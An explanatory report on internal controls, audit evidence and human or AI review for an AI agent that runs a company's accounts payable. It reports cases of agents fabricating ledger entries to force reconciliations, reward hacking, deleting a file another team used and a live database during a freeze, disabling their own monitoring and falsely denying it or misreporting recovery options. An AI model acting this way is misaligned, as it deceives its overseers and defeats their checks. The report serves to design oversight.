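A single cause can also affect very few payments. Suppose the company receives invoices in 50 layouts and the agent misreads every invoice in one of them. If that layout accounts for 0.5% of payments, a random sample of 60 has the same 26% chance of including one. A reviewer who checks one invoice from each layout will find the fault in 50 checks. Emett and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which an AI read the unfamiliar wording of a vendor's new contract template as "no discount". The team responded by automatically flagging new types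 of template, so that checks focused on where errors were most likely.

A random sample of 60 out of 2,800 payments still has only about a 2% chance of including the Harbour Cleaning payment, whereas the list of new suppliers would always show it.

### Whether the money can come back

Fast detection matters less when the company can recover the money. Suppose the agent overpays regular suppliers by $450,000 before the controller notices. The company can ask for refunds or deduct the overpayment from the next invoices. It might recover nearly all of the money, even if the controller took a month to find the error.

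Now suppose a forged email leads the agent to send ten payments, totaling $25,000, to a fraudster's account, and the fraudster withdraws the money that afternoon. A daily review finds the payments the next morning, but the company recovers none of the money. It may lose more than it would from the larger error, even though it found this one much sooner.

A company can therefore set the review interval for each kind of payment by how recoverable it is. Weekly review may suit payments to long-standing suppliers whose bank accounts have not changed. Prior approval matters most for a first payment to a new account, because even daily review may be too late. A daily cap at the bank would limit losses that approval fails to prevent. If payments to new accounts were capped at $100,000 a day, nine days of fraud through them would cost at most $900,000.

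Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* provides some rough evidence on recoverability. It collects 3,607 public reports by users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI model sorted the reports by the harm done.

| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

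The remaining reports have no rating. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the published ones come from sites used mainly by software developers, such as GitHub and Hacker News. Irreversible losses could well be more common in payments, because a company cannot reverse a bank transfer the way a developer can often restore a deleted file from a backup. Still, the figures suggest that treating every agent mistake as an emergency would be wrong.

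### How well later checks find human fraud

The best-known data on how organisations detect fraud come from a survey that fraud examiners have repeated for 30 years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people used their jobs to steal from or otherwise exploit their employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000. A quarter of the cases cost $600,000 or more.

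| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 |

The losses by method come from subsets of the cases, with only 77 for reconciliation, so they are not exactly comparable to the overall median.

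Management review and reconciliation, the two most familiar substitutes for segregation of duties, together detected 18% of the frauds. Yet 71% of the victim organisations had management review in place when the fraud occurred. Even if every fraud detected by management review was at one of these organisations, the review first exposed the fraud at fewer than one in five of them.

Organisations with management review still did better than those without it. Their median loss was $84,000, compared with $186,000, and the median fraud lasted 10 months rather than 18. Organisations that proactively monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those that did not, and the median fraud lasted 9 months rather than 16. These gaps may overstate the effect of each control, because an organisation that reviews its transactions carefully probably has other good controls.

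COSO and the PCAOB staff accepted management review as a fallback for small organisations, but these organisations often lacked it. Only 41% of fraud victims with fewer than 100 employees had management review, compared with 79% of larger ones. Billing schemes, which include the use of invented suppliers, made up 28% of cases at the small organisations and 18% at the larger ones.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so nearly a quarter of all the frauds came to light because an employee reported them. A company that replaces five clerks with an agent has fewer people to notice an odd invoice. Customers, who supplied 21% of the tips, and vendors, who supplied 11%, would remain. A vendor is likely to complain about a missing payment but has less reason to report one that is too high, and nobody outside the company would miss the money paid to Harbour Cleaning.

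The same delays in detection would also allow larger losses at an agent's pace. The median billing scheme lasted 14 months and cost $90,000, or about $6,400 a month. An agent that overpays every invoice by 5% would lose more than $90,000 before the end of the second day. If nobody noticed for 12 months, the independent errors in the example would cost about $1.8 million, which is still below materiality, and the 5% overpayment would cost about $18 million.

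The survey cannot show how likely a review is to catch a fraud, because it includes only detected frauds. ACFE acknowledges that its cases do not represent all occupational fraud. Suppose reviews find 13 frauds, other methods find 87, and another 100 stay hidden. Reviews would then account for 13% of detected frauds but would have caught only 6.5% of all frauds. The data also leave out people who chose not to steal because a review might catch them, so the survey may understate the value of reviews.

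The cases also concern deliberate fraud, and only 11% involved no concealment. An agent that misreads an invoice normally has no reason to hide the error, so a reviewer might find it sooner than a clerk's theft.

### Books that balance and are still wrong

Some thieves tamper with the check. In 7% of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator forced or altered a reconciliation, and in 19% they created false transactions in the accounting system. But a reconciliation can balance even when entries are wrong and no one has tampered with it, as happened for Harbour Cleaning.

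Emett and colleagues give an example they call "The Vanishing Accrual". An accrual is an expense that a company records when it receives a service, before the bill arrives. A corporate accounting team used generative AI to record accruals automatically from past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI did not detect the change and failed to record the monthly expense.

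The team found the omission at the end of the month, when it compared actual figures with expected ones. By then the error had delayed the monthly close, and it contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at every close, and thresholds above which a person must investigate a variance immediately.

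The case is a useful example of late detection, although the company and the amounts are not identified. Suppose the supplier charged $30,000 a month. No money had left the company, so the bank reconciliation would have balanced, and a sample of recorded entries would not have revealed the missing one. Only someone who expected a $30,000 expense could notice that it was missing. The delay did little harm because the team could correct the books with another entry. If the same AI had paid $30,000 to the wrong account, a review at the end of the month might have been too late to recover the money.

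An agent may also make a reconciliation balance by entering false data. In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software company, ran *AccountingBench*, a test in which AI models closed a real company's books month after month. The strongest models did well at first, but their errors accumulated over the year. When the totals did not match, some models used unrelated or invented transactions to make up the difference.

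Those models are now well behind the current ones, so their error rates are out of date. The problem they had with reconciliation could still arise wherever an agent has to make two totals agree and can also write to the books. Suppose the bank statement shows $4,800 more going out than the ledger does. A careful bookkeeper would look for the missing invoice, but an agent could record $4,800 of "miscellaneous expenses" to make the reconciliation balance. A controller who checks only the final difference would see zero in both cases, but would have a good chance of noticing the unsupported entry by also reading the list of entries made during the reconciliation.

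### How often current agents cheat

More recent evidence comes from general tests of agents rather than accounting. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to appear successful instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

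*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments and reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A payables agent that has to clear its queue by Friday could similarly mark a disputed invoice as resolved.

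The rates differ greatly between models. The last column applies the sampling formula to each rate to show how likely a reviewer's random sample of 60 runs would be to include at least one case of cheating.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance that 60 runs include a case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 38% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | More than 99.9% |
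| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | More than 99.9% |

A company that replaces one model with another may therefore need a different review, even if the agent's instructions and permissions stay the same. The best models cheat so rarely that a modest sample will usually miss it, and after months of clean samples the company may decide to review less. This may be acceptable for small, independent errors, because rare errors also cost less in total. It is more dangerous if the rare failure is a large payment or an error that repeats.

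These rates don't measure how often a model mishandles invoices, so multiplying 0.8% by 400 payments a day would not give a reliable estimate of daily failures. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for a company to judge how closely the items resemble its own work. An average can also hide failures concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would still score 0.8%. If the company's payables process resembled that scenario, the relevant figure would be 20%.

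Measured rates of cheating can also be too low, because they include only the cheating that is detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and tested the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. AISI warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its figures are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

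*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users, offers more encouraging evidence. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one if somebody had used it. Like ACFE's survey, the collection can include only what someone found, so it would miss an agent that had successfully erased its traces.

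## Can the logs be trusted and the control tested?

A controller who reviews an agent's work afterwards depends on records, some of which the agent may have written. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally considered more reliable than evidence from inside it. When one agent holds all four duties, a reviewer can apply the same reasoning by asking how far the agent could have influenced each record.

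The table ranks four kinds of evidence about the $4,800 payment to Harbour Cleaning, starting with the most independent.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the controller gets directly from the bank | $4,800 went to a particular account on March 3 | Who approved the payment, or whether anyone did any cleaning |
| A log that the agent cannot alter | The agent's login created the supplier at 9:02 and approved the invoice at 9:04 | Whether the approval was right, or what the agent did in other systems |
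| A log that the agent can alter | Ordinary mistakes that remain in the log | Whether someone or something has changed or deleted entries |
| The agent's own explanation | Where the reviewer might look first | Whether the agent did what it describes |

According to the PCAOB, collecting more evidence does not make up for its poor quality. Ten thousand lines from a log that the agent can edit may be weaker evidence than one bank statement. The auditor also has to resolve conflicts between records, for example if the agent's log names the controller as the approver of Harbour Cleaning but the accounting system shows the agent's own login.

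### Records from outside the company

A bank statement is less independent if the agent downloads it. At the payables company, the agent downloads the statement every month, so a controller who reads that copy has to trust the agent not to have changed it. The controller can avoid this by logging in to the bank separately.

The PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed on to them. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for a company whose year ends in December, it first applies to the 2026 audit.

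The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which is not binding, illustrates the rule. In one example, a bank sends a company a daily feed of customer payments, and the company's software converts it into another format. The auditor compares selected payments with bank statements whose reliability the auditor has already evaluated. The same test would work for outgoing payments if the agent handled the feed.

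In another example, the company receives supplier invoices as PDFs and stores them unchanged. Each invoice is a small part of total expenses, and the risk of misstatement is low. The auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility of a modification that matters, so does not test the files separately. That conclusion would be harder to reach if an agent could replace files in the store. The Harbour Cleaning bill would be false even if its stored copy had never been modified.

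A blockchain, a ledger shared among many parties, has similar limits. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) examined 1,700 transactions on a public blockchain. Such a ledger can independently show that payments settled and in what order, but other evidence is needed to show whether the payer had authority or received the service.

### Logs inside the company

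The accounting system's own log is usually the best internal record if the agent cannot alter it. Even if the system blocks edits to old entries, an agent can still leave a gap in the log if it can switch off logging, shorten how long the company keeps entries or give itself administrator rights. The company can reduce this risk by immediately copying every entry to a separate system where the agent has no login.

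Even a log that nobody can alter may contain unverified statements written by the agent. Suppose the approval screen has a comment field, and the agent enters "Site manager confirmed the cleaning." The log preserves that comment even if nobody asked the site manager. The accounting system itself records the login and the time, so a reviewer can trust those more than the comment.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, points out that logs can prove what happened without proving that a limit held. One of its examples is a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send it before the required approval. Suppose the log shows a year of payments, all with prior approval. The software may have blocked every early attempt, or the agent may never have made one. A colleague could check whether the software blocks unapproved payments by submitting one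 in a test copy of the system.

A log that the agent can alter still helps find ordinary errors, but it is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one falsely denied doing so. The payables company should therefore check whether its agent can access the monitoring software as well as the log.

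### The agent's own account

An agent's account of its work can be wrong even when it sounds candid. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) describes a July 2025 incident in which Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. During a freeze meant to prevent changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It told Lemkin that the system's recovery function would not work, but he then recovered the data manually.

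The details come mainly from Lemkin's social media posts, although Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. In either case, a reviewer should check the agent's claim independently. For example, if the payables agent reports that the bank cannot recall a payment, the controller should call the bank.

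The agent's explanation can still save time. If the agent's stated reason for approving Harbour Cleaning is a contract, the controller can ask for the contract. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping such explanations separate from the record of why a payment went through. In their design, a separate program applies fixed rules to determine whether the agent may act and records a standard reason, such as a missing approval. An auditor can check that reason against the rules without relying on the agent's explanation.

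### Is the log complete and accurate?

To test a log's accuracy, auditors pick entries from it and compare them with invoices, approvals and bank records. This cannot reveal missing entries, so to test completeness they start from a separate record and look for each item in the log.

Suppose the bank statement for March shows 1,670 payments to suppliers totaling $1 million, while the agent's log shows 1,667 totaling $985,600. Three payments are missing from the log, and the $14,400 difference would fit three payments of $4,800 to Harbour Cleaning. Every entry in the log could still be accurate.

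The bank statement is no help with actions that move no money, such as changing a supplier's address or rejecting an invoice. Other records can fill some of the gap:

- The mail server's count of invoices received should match the number that the agent paid, rejected or still holds.
- If the system numbers its log entries in sequence, a missing number suggests a deletion.
- A colleague can make a harmless change to a test supplier and check that it appears in the log.

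These tests miss anything the agent does through a channel nobody thought to include. If the agent also has a company card, its card payments may appear in neither the supplier log nor the bank's list of transfers. The company therefore needs a full list of the agent's logins and payment methods. Gong and colleagues note a similar limit in their own design. Even if it records every action that passes through it, it cannot prove that nothing happened elsewhere, so someone independent has to test the claim that the record is complete.

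The auditor can test the controls that keep the log complete and accurate instead of testing the log itself. The PCAOB allows either approach for information that a company produces, but also requires the auditor to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. A log of daily totals could be complete and accurate but useless for finding one false supplier. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reduces a bulletin on common audit deficiencies to the single idea that auditors must understand where the data comes from.

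The PCAOB allows auditors to examine every item where software can do the test effectively, so a company with a complete log could also compare all 1,670 payments with the supplier file in a later review, instead of sampling 60. The comparison would find every payment to an account that is not on file, but it would not flag Harbour Cleaning, because the agent put that account in the file.

### Reconstructing one payment

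A list of payments shows what the agent did, but a reviewer who finds a bad one also needs to know how it happened. Sure argues that a company must be able to reconstruct an agent's instructions, sources, tool calls and approvals, among other things, and that simple logging is not enough because the records have to connect with one another. For the payables agent, the essential records would be these:

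| Record | Example for Harbour Cleaning | What the reviewer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Login AP-01, which only the payables agent uses | Whether the agent or an employee acted |
| Instruction | The standing instructions, the email and the invoice | Whether the agent misread the invoice or followed a forged request |
| Model and configuration version | The model's version, instructions version 14 and a $5,000 approval limit | Which other payments the same version handled |
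| Approvals | No person approved the supplier | Whether an approval was missing, late or from the wrong person |
| Linked entries | One reference number in the email, accounting and bank records | Which supplier record and invoice led to the payment |

The company has to save these records when the agent acts, because running the agent again later might give a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old model. A reviewer can repeat a fixed check, such as whether the payment was above the approval limit, more easily than the agent's run, provided the company saved the inputs and the rule.

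According to Gong and colleagues, a payment receipt alone does not prove that the payment was authorized, and a record of the decision alone does not prove that the payment happened or that the company received what it paid for. In the example, the bank's record would show that the money left and the accounting log would show that the agent approved the payment, but neither would show that nobody cleaned the office. To find that out, the reviewer would have to ask someone who works there.

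Gong and colleagues also built a prototype that saves such records and ran it on 48 synthetic cases. It filled in all 13 evidence fields they had defined. It also blocked all 36 unauthorised actions, such as payments with a substituted recipient or a missing approval. A version that ran its checks in the same software layer as the agent let 20 through, and one with no independent check let all 36 through. All three accepted the eight legitimate requests. The tests used no live AI model and the researchers designed the cases themselves, so the results show that the mechanism works as specified but don't measure how often it would stop a real error or fraud.

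### When several users share one login

Software often connects to other systems through a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. KPMG warns that shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail. Suppose the payables agent, a nightly import program and two IT employees all use the login "finance-service". The log shows that finance-service created a supplier record for Harbour Cleaning at 9:02. Even if the log is complete, accurate and impossible to alter, the reviewer can't tell from it which of the four created the record.

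A shared login also makes it impossible to show from the log that duties were separate. If one agent approves invoices and another pays them, but both use finance-service, the log looks the same as it would if a single agent did both. Controls that depend on identity apply to every user of the login, so the accounting software cannot block one without blocking the others. If the controller suspends the login after a false payment, the nightly import that uses it stops too.

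The remedy is a separate login for each agent. Gong and colleagues would go further and give every running copy of an agent its own identity and a named person accountable for it. If the company runs three copies of its payables agent to clear a backlog, the reviewer could then tell which copy paid which invoice.

### A different agent by December

The PCAOB requires auditors to judge internal control as of a single date, normally the company's year-end, but a control must have worked long enough before then for the auditor to test it. Auditors often test controls before year-end and update the results later. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence, and so does testing closer to year-end.

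Suppose the auditor tests the controller's weekly supplier review in June and finds it effective. On September 15, the vendor replaces the agent's model. The controller still reads the same list in the same way, but the new model might make mistakes that don't appear on the list, such as treating credit notes as bills. The review would still operate as designed, although the design might no longer cover the main risk.

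To update the June result, the auditor considers how risky the control is, how strong the earlier evidence was, how much of the year remains and whether anything significant may have changed. If the risk is low, the PCAOB says asking questions might be enough. A new model makes relying on questions alone hard to justify. The auditor would probably want to know how the change affected the agent's errors and then test some of the 15 or so weekly reviews left before December 31. If the vendor switched models on December 21 instead, only one or two reviews would remain, which may be too few.

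The old model still matters to the audit, because the agent would already have paid out about $8.5 million by mid-September. If the new arrangement works and has run for long enough, the auditor does not need to test the old controls for the year-end opinion on internal control. A company could therefore get a clean opinion on internal control in December even though its controls over the agent were poor in the spring. But an auditor who relies on controls to reduce other work on the financial statements needs evidence about those controls for the whole period of reliance.

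### What the change records must show

The PCAOB lets auditors test an entirely automated control once and rely on the result in later years if the general IT controls still work and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed. This approach, called benchmarking, suits a fixed rule that compares a payment's bank details with the supplier file, but not an agent's judgement about whether an invoice is genuine, because that judgement can vary and depends on instructions and data that people may change often.

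The auditor needs a history of everything that could alter an agent's behaviour. That includes the model, instructions, tools, permissions and settings such as approval limits, which COSO's guidance already tells companies to control. Each entry should show the old and new versions, the exact time of the switch, who approved it, who released it and what tests came first. The exact time lets the auditor sort payments by version. If the agent misreads credit notes under version 14 of its instructions, the company can check the payments made under that version instead of the whole year's.

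Some changes to an agent may not appear in its logs. KPMG asks how a company would identify shifts in an agent's behaviour when its models or agents do not track changes over time. One way is to test the agent every month on a fixed set of invoices with known correct outcomes. Suppose the agent handles 198 of 200 correctly in August and 190 in September, and all eight additional errors involve credit notes. The company would have good reason to suspect a change even if the vendor had announced none. The set should be stored where the agent cannot access it. It should also include forged emails and invented suppliers, because a perfect score on routine invoices would be little evidence that the agent can detect fraud.

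### Reports on a vendor's agent

When a vendor runs the agent, the company may have few change records of its own. Companies usually rely instead on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting. Some of these reports cover only the design of the controls. The PCAOB does not accept those as evidence that the controls worked, so the company's auditor needs a report that includes tests of how the controls operated and the results.

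The report may also end before the company's fiscal year does. A report for the year to September 30 leaves out the last three months of a fiscal year ending in December, so it would not cover a model update in November. When the gap is significant, the auditor must ask management about changes at the vendor and may need more evidence. The auditor can ask the vendor for information through the company, visit the vendor or request further work from the vendor's auditor.

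A report that covers the right dates can still fail to cover the agent's risks. KPMG advises companies to check whether the report's control objectives address those risks explicitly or include them in objectives for the wider accounting system. An objective such as "only authorised users can change programs" might cover changes by the vendor's engineers but not a new model from the vendor's own supplier. If that supplier is significant, KPMG advises the company to obtain a report on it too.

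SOC 1 reports also list controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's controls to work. At the payables company, these might include limiting the agent's permissions and reviewing new suppliers. The vendor's report would then give no assurance on either. KPMG expects companies to rely more on such controls, performed by people, as vendors build AI into their processes. Certifications of a vendor's AI governance generally do not provide the missing assurance, because they do not directly address the risks to financial reporting.

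The PCAOB also lets an auditor test a company's own checks on its vendor's work, such as independently repeating a selection of transactions. For example, the controller might take 50 invoices each month and work out separately what the company should have paid. The auditor can test that check even if the vendor reveals little about its model.

### Published conclusions

KPMG's paper sets out questions for companies that use agents, and the PCAOB staff's examples explain how to test invoices, a bank feed and tax rates. Neither reports what an auditor or inspector concluded about a control over an agent's work.

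Public audit reports may not reveal much either, because the PCAOB asks auditors for an opinion on internal control as a whole, not on each control. Investors could not learn from a clean opinion on the payables company whether the auditor tested the controller's review, or how many of the agent's payments the auditor examined. But if the review failed badly enough to leave a material weakness, the company would have to disclose that weakness. Failures of these controls are therefore likely to be easier to find in public filings than successes.

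## Can people or other AI systems do the review?

Even a complete and accurate log helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. In the experiments closest to the controller's task, people checked an agent's code, web research or grading rather than its payments, so applying the results to payables requires some inference.

### What people catch and miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of the defect.

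Harbour Cleaning resembles a silent defect because the books balance and nothing prompts the controller to look closer. An AI system's good record may also make people check its work less. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview before the experiment, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but only two of the items were in the cart.

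The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each study had 12 people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest a controller should look at the contract, or call the site manager, before reading the agent's reasons for approving an invoice.

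A much larger experiment tested whether people defer to AI in particular. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the student's work marked each of the five answers right or wrong. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI.

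When the 5 was too low, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair grade if they thought an AI had given it. When the 5 was too high, the label made no significant difference. Approving a false invoice is more like giving too high a grade, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a controller to be more lenient with an agent's approvals than with a clerk's. But the teachers corrected the grade badly in either case. When the 5 should have been a 2, their grades were almost two points from the fair grade on average, although they could have counted the right answers.

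Some experts instead give AI too little weight. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt that AI might make their skills inadequate discounted good AI-based advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. A controller could likewise ignore a correct warning about a supplier.

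Careful human review can still work well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

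Results were worse in a laboratory where a person supervised a team of agents running X-ray experiments. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), in three experiments the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by agents working under a lead agent. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A controller can similarly use knowledge of the business to check whether an agent's results make sense.

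### Hours, false alarms and fatigue

Suppose the payables agent handles 20,000 invoices a year and software sends 10% of them to the controller as exceptions. At five minutes each, the controller would spend about 167 hours a year reviewing the 2,000 exceptions, or a little over three hours a week. The table also shows the larger company, whose agent makes 400 payments a day.

| Exception rate | Hours a year at 20,000 payments | Hours a year at 146,000 payments |
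|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 243 |
| 10% | 167 | 1,217 |
| 30% | 500 | 3,650 |

The controller can spare three hours a week for review. The larger company needs most of a full-time reviewer's hours at 10%, and about two full-time reviewers at 30%.

The exception rate depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 20,000 invoices, that difference would add 160 hours a year to the controller's work. A company choosing an agent should therefore ask both how often the agent is right and how well it identifies its own doubtful cases.

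Most exceptions will be false alarms. If 100 of the 20,000 invoices are wrong and the exception rules catch 80 of them, the other 1,920 of the 2,000 exceptions are correct invoices, or 24 for every wrong one. After months of this, the controller may start to clear exceptions out of habit. Spending one minute on each exception instead of five would cut the year's work from 167 hours to 33, and the log of cleared exceptions would look the same.

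*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files. In 80 of them, a user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts with too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files, contributed to the problems in 31 reports, including some of those 80. A payables prompt that reads "Approve invoice 4417?" would have the same fault, and the controller could give a better answer if it also stated that the supplier was two days old.

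*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a controller approves 2,000 exceptions in a row, that alone does not show that the agent is reliable, because the controller may have stopped checking them.

Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes seems to help somewhat. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who were warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who were not. A company could go further by adding a few fake invoices to the queue each month, with payment blocked, and counting how many the controller stops. That count would also give the auditor direct evidence of whether the review works.

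### The case for an automated monitor

A third position is that a separate AI system should do most of the reviewing. It would examine every transaction as it happens, so supporters can argue that it is a better substitute for segregation of duties than the monthly human review that auditors have long accepted at small companies.

The best reason to think an AI system can do the review is that it can check every invoice. Suppose eight of the 1,670 invoices paid in a month are wrong. A controller who checks a random 60 and never makes a mistake will find, on average, about one wrong invoice every three and a half months. An AI monitor that reads all 1,670 and recognises only half of the wrong ones will find four a month. It can also flag an error within minutes, when the company may still be able to recall the payment.

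The monitor would be cheap. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, paid $23.30 for 270 code reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, or about nine cents each. At that price, checking 20,000 invoices a year would cost about $1,700. A person spending five minutes on each would need 1,667 hours.

An AI reviewer may also open documents that a busy person would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. Several remarked that the AI had read the underlying code, and one wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened it. For payables, the equivalent would be reading the contract behind every invoice.

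Emett and colleagues support part of this case. Their guidance for COSO includes the principle that "GenAI can help govern GenAI", because it allows some monitoring and validation that would otherwise be impossible at scale. Their main example is multi-model validation, in which a company compares an AI model's output with that of an independent model or a fixed algorithm.

They also warn that monitoring systems need monitoring. In one example, a company used generative AI to detect duplicate records in its supplier file. The AI missed matches when new suppliers' amounts were in a local currency format, until the person responsible for it added a step to standardise the format. A monitor therefore adds some review work as well as replacing some. They advise companies to test such a system against past cases, adjust its thresholds regularly, set an expiry date for any rule that silences an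 alert, and require two people to approve changes to what the system looks for.

Fraud may be harder for a monitor to detect than ordinary error. In an article by Gies Business (2025), the accounting researcher Rozario says AI can help internal auditors monitor transactions continuously, but its fraud predictions are not yet reliable. She also says a prediction without an explanation is of limited use because a person still has to validate it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a controller who receives an alert marked only "suspicious" still has to work out why the transaction was flagged.

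### How good is one AI reviewer?

Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 software patches, each at three levels of effort. The researchers ultimately labeled 55 of the patches wrong, although these had passed the usual tests. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and none of the nine combinations of model and effort accepted less than 45%. Overall, the models rejected about 9% of the correct patches.

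These cases are hard by design, since each wrong patch had already passed one set of tests. The labels are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the patch failed to do. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, which makes the unflattering result more credible. If the same rate held for false invoices, a monitor would catch roughly half of those that ordinary checks miss.

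A reviewer also needs something to check against. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI-drafted financial briefs, some with errors that the experimenters had added. The experimenters let it look up a limited number of lines in the companies' financial statements.

| Look-ups allowed | Added errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

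The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each limit, and an invoice can be false in ways that no financial statement would reveal. But a payables monitor that sees only the agent's summary of an invoice closely resembles the case in the top row. The monitor needs its own access to the invoice, the contract and the bank's records.

An AI reviewer's instructions matter as much as its access. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used two AI models to check possible errors in clinical notes written by commercial AI products. Changing only the review instruction raised the share of possible errors that the models confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the same strict instruction, one model flagged 27.8% of the notes and the other 54.8%. A company could therefore sharply reduce its exceptions by rewording the review instruction, without making the agent more accurate.

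An AI reviewer can also miss an error because it lacks a rule that everyone in the business takes for granted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke only the conventions of a particular trade, such as a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which family of models did the review. One program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five reviews, the AI reviewer called the method correct and objected to something else. In accounts payable, when an invoice leaves out a discount that the contract gives the company, the monitor can catch the overcharge only if it has the contract and knows to apply its terms.

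### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Suppose 1,000 false invoices arrive and the agent approves 10% of them, or 100. The monitor also misses 10% of false invoices. If the two make their mistakes independently, the monitor misses ten of the 100 that the agent approved, so 1% of the false invoices get past both.

The 1% holds only if a false invoice that fools the agent is no more likely than any other to fool the monitor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If each checker misses a share p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

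share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

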